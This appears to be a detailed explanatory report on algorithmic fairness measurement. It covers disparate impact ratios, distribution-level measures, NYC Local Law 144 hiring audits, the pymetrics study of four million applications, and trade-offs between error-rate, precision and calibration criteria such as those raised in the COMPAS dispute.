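With averages of 500 and 450, the largest difference is at 475, halfway between them. That cut-off selects 59.9% of the higher group and 40.1% of the lower group, so the distance is 19.7 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the scale, since stretching or shifting everybody's scores only moves the cut-off at which the largest difference occurs. However, it reveals little about highly selective decisions. At a cut-off of 700 the selection rates differ by only 1.7 points, although one is less than a third of the other, and even a much larger gap there need not affect the distance. (Lenders also use "KS" for how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. A high KS is good in that sense and bad in this one.)

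The Wasserstein-1 distance adds up the differences at all the cut-offs instead of taking the largest:

$$W_1 = \int |r_a(t) - r_b(t)|\,dt$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's distribution. In the example it is 50 points, because raising every score in the lower group by 50 makes the distributions identical. Jiang and colleagues prove that for scores between 0 and 1, this distance equals the average difference in selection rates if every cut-off is equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, 50 points is 5% of the range, so the average difference is 5 percentage points.

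That average includes cut-offs such as 50 and 950, at which almost everyone or almost no one succeeds. For cut-offs between 300 and 700, the average difference is about 12 points. A vendor could therefore make the distance look small by reporting it as a share of a very wide scale.

A third option is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 50% under parity and 64% in the example. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a related test, which trains a classifier to guess people's group from their scores and measures how well it ranks them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the scores contain no information about group membership.

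*Retiring ∆DP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual demographic parity gap does not measure violations precisely and that distribution-level measures should replace it. This is right for a score with many uses. But an employer with a fixed cut-off of 700 needs the disparate impact ratio at 700, and the distance between the whole distributions could distract from it.

### Aligning the distributions

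A developer can create parity by taking each person's rank within their group and giving them the score at that rank in a common target distribution. Feldman and colleagues repair input features in a similar way, but this method changes the finished score.

Jiang and colleagues work out which target distribution reverses the fewest decisions, averaged over all possible cut-offs. It is the barycentre, the distribution with the smallest total Wasserstein-1 distance to the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. With two groups of different sizes, this is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's scores change. Its members each gain 50 points if they are the lower-scoring group and lose 50 points if they are the higher-scoring one.

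Suppose instead that the groups are the same size and the developer splits the adjustment equally, adding 25 points to the scores of the lower-scoring group and subtracting 25 from those of the higher-scoring group. At a cut-off of 500, the selection rates change from 50% and 31% to 40% each. The employer now accepts members of the lower-scoring group who originally scored 475 or more and rejects members of the higher-scoring group who originally scored below 525. If the original scores predicted performance correctly for both groups, some of the people accepted will do worse on average than some of those rejected.

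Statisticians often measure this loss by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and results. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, moving everyone by 25 points adds 25², or 625, to the error. More generally, if the groups make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the population and their distributions differ only by a gap of $\delta$ in the averages, the smallest possible increase is

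$$p_a\,p_b\,\delta^2$$

Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the cost. If the labels are biased, part of this measured loss is only a departure from past mistakes.

Full parity can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal. If the standard deviations are 100 and 150, a developer has to widen one distribution and narrow the other until both are 125. For groups of the same size, this adds another 625 to the squared error. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) object to this loss of accuracy when only the averages matter, as might be the case for salary recommendations. They train models that equalise the averages without forcing the rest of the distributions to match. On a benchmark built from 21 data sets, their methods matched or improved on existing ones in combining accuracy with equal averages. Equalising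 only the averages seems reasonable for salaries or prices, but it is riskier for a score that will have a cut-off, because the spread then affects who succeeds.

The distributions can also be partly aligned. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) argues that exact parity is nearly always impossible to achieve when the usefulness of the predictions also matters, and proposes an approximate version. Jiang and colleagues show how to move each distribution only part of the way towards the target while changing as few decisions as possible.

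Legal limits may matter more than accuracy. Adjusting a finished score by group raises the same problem under Title VII as setting separate cut-offs for each group. Relman Colfax explain that in lending, using a protected trait as a variable in a credit model is itself unlawful, with limited exceptions. Jiang and colleagues offer a version that uses group membership only during training, but it is open to Lipton and colleagues' objection about hair length. Many of the lending specialists Black and colleagues interviewed said their firms avoided such methods. The firms mostly removed one input at a time and retrained the model, which several of the specialists considered ineffective for complex systems.

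### When the protected trait is a number

Age has no natural groups, so anyone who applies the p%-rule to it has to create some, and the result can depend on where they draw the line. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four age bands:

| Age | 20–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If an auditor compares people under 50 with everyone else, both groups have an approval rate of 50% and the ratio is 1. Comparing the youngest band with the next one gives a ratio of 0.67.

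Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, let the data determine the groups. Their method looks for the division that makes the selection rates $r_k$ vary most around the overall rate $r$, counting each group by its share $\pi_k$ of the population:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,(r_k - r)^2$$

With three groups, it would separate the youngest and oldest applicants from the two middle bands. Shilova and colleagues applied it to skin tone, measured as a continuous colour in two collections of face photographs, and found patterns of discrimination that the usual categories had hidden. But a search for the most unequal groups will find some inequality in almost any sample, so an auditor should check the groups on new data before drawing conclusions.

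Other researchers measure dependence on age without creating groups. Ordinary correlation isn't enough, because it detects only straight-line relationships. In the lender's data it is zero, since approval rises with age and then falls again. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, propose maximal correlation, also called HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. It is the highest correlation that any transformations $f$ and $g$ of the trait and the score can produce:

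$$HGR(A,S) = \max_{f,g}\ \text{corr}\big(f(A),\,g(S)\big)$$

It is zero only if age and the score are completely independent, so it tests for full demographic parity.

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, identify three problems with maximal correlation. First, if every applicant has a different age in days, some function of age can reproduce every score exactly, so the measure reaches 1 even for random scores. Software has to restrict the functions to prevent this, which makes the result depend on technical settings. Second, the measure reacts to differences in the spread of scores even when the averages are equal. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the score will have a cut-off. Third, it ignores scale. If a lender compresses its interest rates from a range of 5–25% to a range of 10–15%, the gap between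 old and young borrowers shrinks by three quarters, but maximal correlation stays the same.

Their alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), measures how strongly the average score changes along a curve that the user chooses. For a straight line it is the size of the slope:

$$\left|\frac{\text{cov}(A,S)}{\text{var}(A)}\right|$$

If average interest rates rise by 0.1 percentage points with each year of age, the measure equals 0.1. For a trait with two values, it equals the difference between the groups' averages, so despite its name it generalises the difference rather than the ratio. The straight-line version would miss the lender's treatment of the young and the old, but a version that fits a curve could detect it.

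Two further measures compare the average score at each age with the overall average. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, use the average size of the difference. Petrulionyte and colleagues use the variance, which they call DPVar, and estimate it by training a second model to predict the scores from the protected trait. This estimation method scales better to several traits. They calculate that directly extending the older method's software to ten traits would require evaluating it at 3.57 trillion points.

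If approval rates are constant within each age band, the measures give these results for the lender:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| p%-rule, under 50 against 50 and over | 100% |
| Ordinary correlation | 0 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.2 |
| GeDI, straight line | 0 |
| Generalised demographic parity | 10 percentage points |
| DPVar | 0.01 |

No agency has set a threshold for any of the last four, and few people outside the field could judge whether a maximal correlation of 0.2 is large. A single measure of dependence also doesn't show who is at a disadvantage, as Shilova and colleagues point out about maximal correlation and GeDI. A graph of the approval rate at each age, with confidence intervals, would show that this lender approves the youngest and oldest applicants least often.

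## What have audits using the ratio found, and what do they miss?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish disparate impact ratios for them. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. Most of the published ratios are above 0.8. But a 2026 study of four million applications to one vendor's system found low ratios for many individual jobs. These low ratios disappeared when the researchers combined the jobs in the way the city's rules allow.

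### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City defines an automated employment decision tool as a process derived from machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules narrow this definition considerably, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer who treats the score as one of several equally weighted criteria can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply.

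Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an independent auditor must have tested a covered tool within the past year. The auditor must assess disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, but need not assess it by age or disability. The city excludes auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

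New York City's Local Law 144 requires no particular ratio and no action in response to a low one, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. In a worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the Asian women, 25% score above the median, compared with 75% of the Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The city's ban on discrimination still applies, but a different agency enforces it.

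### The scoring rate

When a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of the group's members who score above the median for all applicants. This lets the auditor assess the tool without knowing any employer's cut-off, but the resulting ratio may be very different from the ratio at the cut-off an employer uses.

Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. The median is halfway between the averages, a quarter of a standard deviation from each, so the ratio is

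$$\frac{1-\Phi(0.25)}{1-\Phi(-0.25)} = \frac{40.1\%}{59.9\%} = 0.67$$

The audit gives 0.67 for every employer that uses the tool, but the ratio of selection rates depends on each employer's cut-off. With this same gap, it ranged from 0.82 at the lowest cut-off considered earlier to 0.27 at the highest. An employer's hiring therefore looks worse in the audit than it is if the cut-off is low, and much better than it is if the cut-off is high.

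A tool can also reach 0.80 by the city's method and still produce large disparities. If the groups are equal in size, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations between their average scores. With that gap, an employer that sets a cutoff to select the top 2% of the higher-scoring group will select only about 1% of the other group.

The mix of applicants also affects the ratio, because it moves the median. With the same gap of half a standard deviation, the ratio is 0.63 if the lower-scoring group makes up a tenth of the applicants and 0.71 if it makes up nine-tenths. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and explain which cut-offs employers use.

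### What employers have published

Researchers had trouble finding the audits. Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports. They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether their tools are covered. They called this situation "null compliance". Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

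In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because an audit that covers every combination of sex and race can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios are probably due to sampling error in small groups.

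Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these sets of results. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

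Some of the audits reveal nothing about the tool. The city lets auditors use "test data" if there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives groups similar scoring rates however biased the real tool is. In addition, 54% of audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

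An employer can also rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, because the city lets auditors combine data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits posted by different companies. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared the same analyses, and a job applicant reading Pfizer's report couldn't tell how much of the data came from Pfizer.

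In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The review covered the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's work up to June 2025. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

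The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits with fewer errors, but it would not change the scoring rate or stop auditors from pooling employers' data, since the rules provide for both.

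### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used much better data than any published audit. The data came from pymetrics, the hiring-software company that made Audit-AI, and covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, the company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

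Applicants to these positions play up to 16 online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its own research, although some clients divide the scores into more categories. They treated all other applications as rejected because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all. On average, 58.2% of applications to a position received a recommendation.

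With all positions combined, the recommendation rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, which is above four-fifths. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as the Uniform Guidelines do for each job. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group only if the group's ratio to the highest group was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. This test is stricter than the four-fifths rule alone. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

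| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the white rate, all positions combined | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had used the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

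With the correction, 82 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, six on Hispanic applicants and four on white applicants. Without it, the number for Black applicants was 136. Disparities between men and women were rare.

Combining jobs can hide disparities in two ways. They may cancel out, as in this invented example:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
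|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, gave the trade magazine Human Resources Director a similar illustration and said it was roughly the pattern they had found (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). But 82 positions were flagged for Black applicants and only four for white applicants, so large disparities in opposite directions probably explain only part of the result.

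Combining jobs can also hide a disparity by diluting it. Suppose nine jobs each select 50 of 100 applicants from both groups, and a tenth selects 25 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. The ratio is 0.5 in the tenth job and 0.95 overall. In the pymetrics data, even combining jobs within an occupation hid most of the problem. For computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions had an adverse impact on them after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in the study with overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

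Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position, and they criticise New York's worked example for combining data across employers. Their recommendation fits the law better than pooling. In *Teal*, the Supreme Court refused to let an employer's overall results excuse one unjustified exam, and it is hard to see why balanced results at other companies should excuse a model used for one job. But many positions have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, so an auditor may need to report both separate and combined results.

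The low ratios are surprising because pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before a client uses it. In an earlier study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training included a limit on adverse impact. A likely explanation is that a model can meet the limit on its training data but exceed it among the people who later apply.

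Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study written for the public, overstates the findings when it concludes that the tools increase racial bias. The study could not compare the tools with what the same employers would have done without them. The summary also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with an adverse impact on their group, but that is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 31%.

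The study covers one vendor, whose games differ from résumé screening, and the data end in 2022. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the models picked good employees, whether a less discriminatory alternative existed or whom the employers eventually hired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) approaches that last question by following candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency.

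### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one performance counted towards every application in that time. 42 of the models served more than one employer, so an applicant who failed at one company automatically failed at any other that used the same model.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. At every number of applications, they found more people rejected by all the positions they applied to than chance would produce. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, only about 21, or 4%,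 got no recommendation, but the broader pattern comes from more than 500,000 people who applied more than once.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be a distinctive effect of one vendor assessing everybody.

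This comparison is less convincing than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers who never shared a tool would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that without a measure of applicants' quality, they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. They do show clearly that ten applications through one vendor give an applicant fewer real chances than ten independent decisions would.

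The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, which produced usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them, but nobody applies for every job. In a simulation limited to models that shared applicants with those a person had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

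The disparate impact ratio cannot detect the harm done when every employer rejects the same applicants. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of the men and half of the women. All ten reject about one applicant in 1,000 if they decide independently, but half of the applicants if they all use the same model. The ratio is 1 at every employer in both cases.

### Tests with invented applicants

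Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending out fictional job applications. Kline and colleagues found evidence of discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions they tested, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Researchers can use the same method to test a language model that screens résumés. They give it identical résumés under different names, count how often it recommends each group and apply the four-fifths threshold to the results.

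With this design, any systematic difference must come from the name. Real hiring data can rarely establish that, because applicants differ in many other ways. A researcher can also run the test before any real person is affected, and repeat it often enough to make sampling error small.

But résumés that differ only in the name lack the differences that usually cause disparate impact. The delivery company's model from earlier, which rejects anyone with a gap in their employment, selects 75% of real men and 45% of real women. If a researcher tests it with pairs of these résumés, it will treat both members of every pair alike, and the ratio will be 1. The test is therefore better at finding disparate treatment than disparate impact.

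It is also hard to predict real hiring outcomes from a low ratio in such a test. The ratio depends on the names, the instructions and how many candidates the researcher tells the model to select, all of which may differ when an employer uses the model. The test shows that the model reacts to names, which is reason enough to investigate it, but the ratio for real applicants could be higher or lower.

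### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't report their race or sex. New York City tells auditors to leave these applicants out of the ratios and state how many there were. Under the city's guidance, auditors also should not infer demographic data, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) notes. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% were missing race or sex for some applicants, and several were missing it for far more applicants than they included.

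To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme values each ratio could have. If $x$ applicants are unknown, and a group has $n$ known members of whom $s$ were selected, its true selection rate must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

A group's selection rate would be lowest if all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing these two limits by the highest group's selection rate gives a range for the ratio.

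The city's résumé-screening example includes 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The tool selects 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men, for a ratio of 0.98, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17 depending on the sex of the unknown applicants. The tool selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants, for a ratio of 0.85, which could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78 depending on the unknown applicants' race. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 once unknown applicants are taken into account.

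Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is very unlikely. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which takes no extra effort and narrows the range. If the tool had selected 120 of the 250 unknown applicants in the city's example, the range for women would shrink to between 0.88 and 1.08.

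In the pymetrics data, 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to infer race and did not try to estimate the missing data. They think they undercounted adverse impact because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They probably did undercount the positions with adverse impact, but the ratios themselves could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from people who don't.

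Guessing people's race or sex, for instance from names and addresses, keeps everyone in the calculation but introduces errors. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60. If the auditor wrongly assigns a random 20% of each group to the other, the rates appear to be 46% and 34%, and the ratio rises to 0.74. If the auditor wrongly assigns 30%, the ratio rises to 0.82 and the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

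Guessing race can also exaggerate a disparity if the errors are related to who is selected. Suppose an employer selects 90 of 200 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Thirty of the Black applicants live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and the employer selects 15 of them. An auditor who guesses race from addresses counts these 30 as white. That leaves 21 selections among the other 70 Black applicants, and the ratio appears to be 0.66. An auditor who has to guess should first test the method on applicants whose race is known, and compare the ratio it gives for them with the true one.

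## What can equal selection rates not show, and which other measures have been proposed?

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 members of A and 30 members of B are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well. A model that made no mistakes would select those 80 people and nobody else. Its selection rates would be 50% and 30%, so its disparate impact ratio would be 0.6 and it would fail the four-fifths rule.

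To reach 0.8, the employer could select 40 members of B. Even if these include all 30 who are qualified, the other 10 are unqualified. The false positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom the model selects) is then 10 out of 70 in group B, or 14%. The precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) is 30 out of 40, or 75%. In group A, the false positive rate is still zero and the precision is still 100%. The employer could also get above 0.8 by rejecting 13 qualified members of A. Better data would not help, because the original model was already right about everyone.

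In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this objection to demographic parity, an even stricter measure that requires a ratio of 1. In their view, a model that predicts exactly what people go on to do can hardly count as discriminatory.

The objection applies more strongly to the p%-rule than to the law. In a disparate impact case, a ratio of 0.6 helps the plaintiff with only the first step, and an employer whose model picks the people who would do the job well has a strong business necessity defence. The p%-rule allows no such defence, so a developer who trains a model to satisfy it with a $p$ of 80 rules out the perfect model.

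### Who counts as qualified

The example assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. Suppose the numbers come from managers' reviews, and the managers unfairly marked down 10 members of B who did the job well. Then 40 members of B are actually qualified, and the model that looked perfect rejects 10 of them. An employer that selects 40 members of B could be making no mistakes, although 10 of them would count as false positives in its records.

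Criminal justice data has a similar problem, because researchers want to know who reoffends but only observe whom the police catch. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have done so. If the police catch reoffenders from one group more often, any measure that relies on these records could be misleading.

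Selection rates avoid this problem because they are calculated without labels, so biased labels can't distort them. Raghavan and Kim count this as an advantage in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

Zafar and colleagues find disparate impact appealing as a measure where past decisions are unreliable, as in recruiting and lending. Where reliable outcomes exist, they consider it misleading, because some of the gap may reflect real differences in qualifications, and closing it may mean passing over qualified people from the other group. They would compare error rates instead.

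This is a sensible way to divide the cases, but a reliable record doesn't settle whether a gap is fair. The census figures for high-school graduation in *Griggs* may well have been accurate, but North Carolina had run segregated schools. A model trained on accurate labels can therefore pass on the effects of earlier discrimination, and somebody has to decide how much of those effects the employer should have to correct.

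### Comparing mistakes

Hardt and colleagues propose a measure called equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among qualified people. If $y=1$ means that a person is qualified, it requires

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, z=0) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, z=1)$$

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of a group's qualified members whom the model selects. Equalised odds, their stricter measure, also requires equal false positive rates. The perfect model satisfies both. The employer that raises the ratio to 0.8 by taking 10 unqualified members of B satisfies equal opportunity, because it selects every qualified person in each group. It does not satisfy equalised odds, because the false positive rate is 0% for A and 14% for B.

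Zafar and colleagues call unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". The term also covers other measures of error, such as the share of rejected people who were qualified.

Real models make mistakes in every group. Suppose one selects 40 of the 50 qualified members of A and 10 of the 50 unqualified ones. A developer could make it treat group B in several ways:

| | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Ratio to A |
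|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Group B, with both error rates equal to A's | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Group B, with true positive rate and precision equal to A's | 24 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 80% | 9% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Group B, with selection rate equal to A's | 28 of 30 | 22 of 70 | 93% | 31% | 56% | 1.00 |

Equalised odds and the four-fifths rule can pull in opposite directions as a model improves. If the model selects a share $t$ of the qualified people and $f$ of the unqualified people in both groups, the ratio is

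$$\frac{0.3t + 0.7f}{0.5t + 0.5f}$$

This ratio is 0.6 if the model selects no unqualified people, and it rises to 1 if the model selects them as often as qualified ones. It is at least 0.8 only when $f$ is at least a third of $t$. An employer whose model has equal error rates and just passes the four-fifths rule would fail it after getting better at screening out unqualified applicants.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives developers better incentives. A model often works less well for a group about which the developer has little data. A developer that has to equalise error rates between groups can't leave that group with worse predictions. It has to improve them or accept less accurate decisions about everyone, so the burden of poor predictions falls on the developer, which is able to improve them.

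The measure can also improve when a system gets worse for one group and no better for the other. Zafar and colleagues' invented police system shows this, although they don't point it out. Two of the three men and two of the three women are carrying weapons. The version that ignores gender stops both armed men but only one of the armed women, so its error rates differ. Another version lets one of the armed men go and treats the women exactly as before, which makes both the error rates and the stop rates equal.

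The method that Hardt and colleagues give for adjusting a finished model, which sometimes uses random decisions, can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer starts with the version in the table that selects 24 qualified and 6 unqualified members of B. To match group A's error rates, the developer could randomly accept about 13% of the members of B whom the model rejected and randomly reject about 3% of those it selected. On average, this would select eight more unqualified members of B and no more qualified ones. The adjustment also depends on group membership, so an employer using it would face the same problem under Title VII as with separate cut-offs.

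### Comparing precision

Predictive parity requires equal precision. If 80% of the people selected from group A turn out to be qualified, 80% of those selected from group B must be too:

$$P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, z=0) = P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, z=1)$$

An employer can eventually check precision, because it learns how the people it hired performed. But the measure leaves out everyone the employer rejected. If a model selects all 50 qualified applicants in A, only 3 of the 30 in B, and no unqualified applicants, its precision is 100% in both groups, even though it rejected 90% of B's qualified applicants.

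The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts an unfavourable outcome, so a false positive is a defendant labelled high-risk who does not reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in question and that its error rates differed by race.

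Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

Other researchers defended COMPAS with a related measure, calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to, and that chance matches the score. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated score gives each person's chance of doing a job well, and an employer selects everyone who scores 50% or above. If the selected members of group A all score 90% and those of group B all score 60%, the precision is 90% for A and 60% for B.

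### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows that when base rates differ, an imperfect model with equal precision can't have equal error rates too. The reason is a matter of counting. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $q$ the precision, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Among the people selected, there are $(1-q)/q$ unqualified people for every qualified one. Counting the same people from the whole group gives $f(1-b)$ unqualified for every $tb$ qualified. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

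$$f = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-q}{q} \times t$$

If a model's precision and true positive rate are both 80% in each group, its false positive rate must be 20% in group A, where half the applicants are qualified, and 8.6% in group B, where 30% are, regardless of the data or training method.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates. If the tool had kept precision equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the white rate, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. But Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in precision makes quite a wide range of error rates possible, and suggested that giving up equal precision may sometimes be the best option.

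The same quantities determine the disparate impact ratio. A group's selection rate is $bt/q$, so

$$\frac{r_B}{r_A} = \frac{b_B}{b_A} \times \frac{t_B}{t_A} \times \frac{q_A}{q_B}$$

If two groups have the same true positive rate and precision, the disparate impact ratio equals the ratio of their base rates. But an auditor who knows only that the ratio is 0.6 can't tell whether a smaller share of group B is qualified, the model overlooks a larger share of its qualified members, or the employer demands stronger evidence before selecting them.

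Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. The last two are the counterparts of equalised odds for a score.

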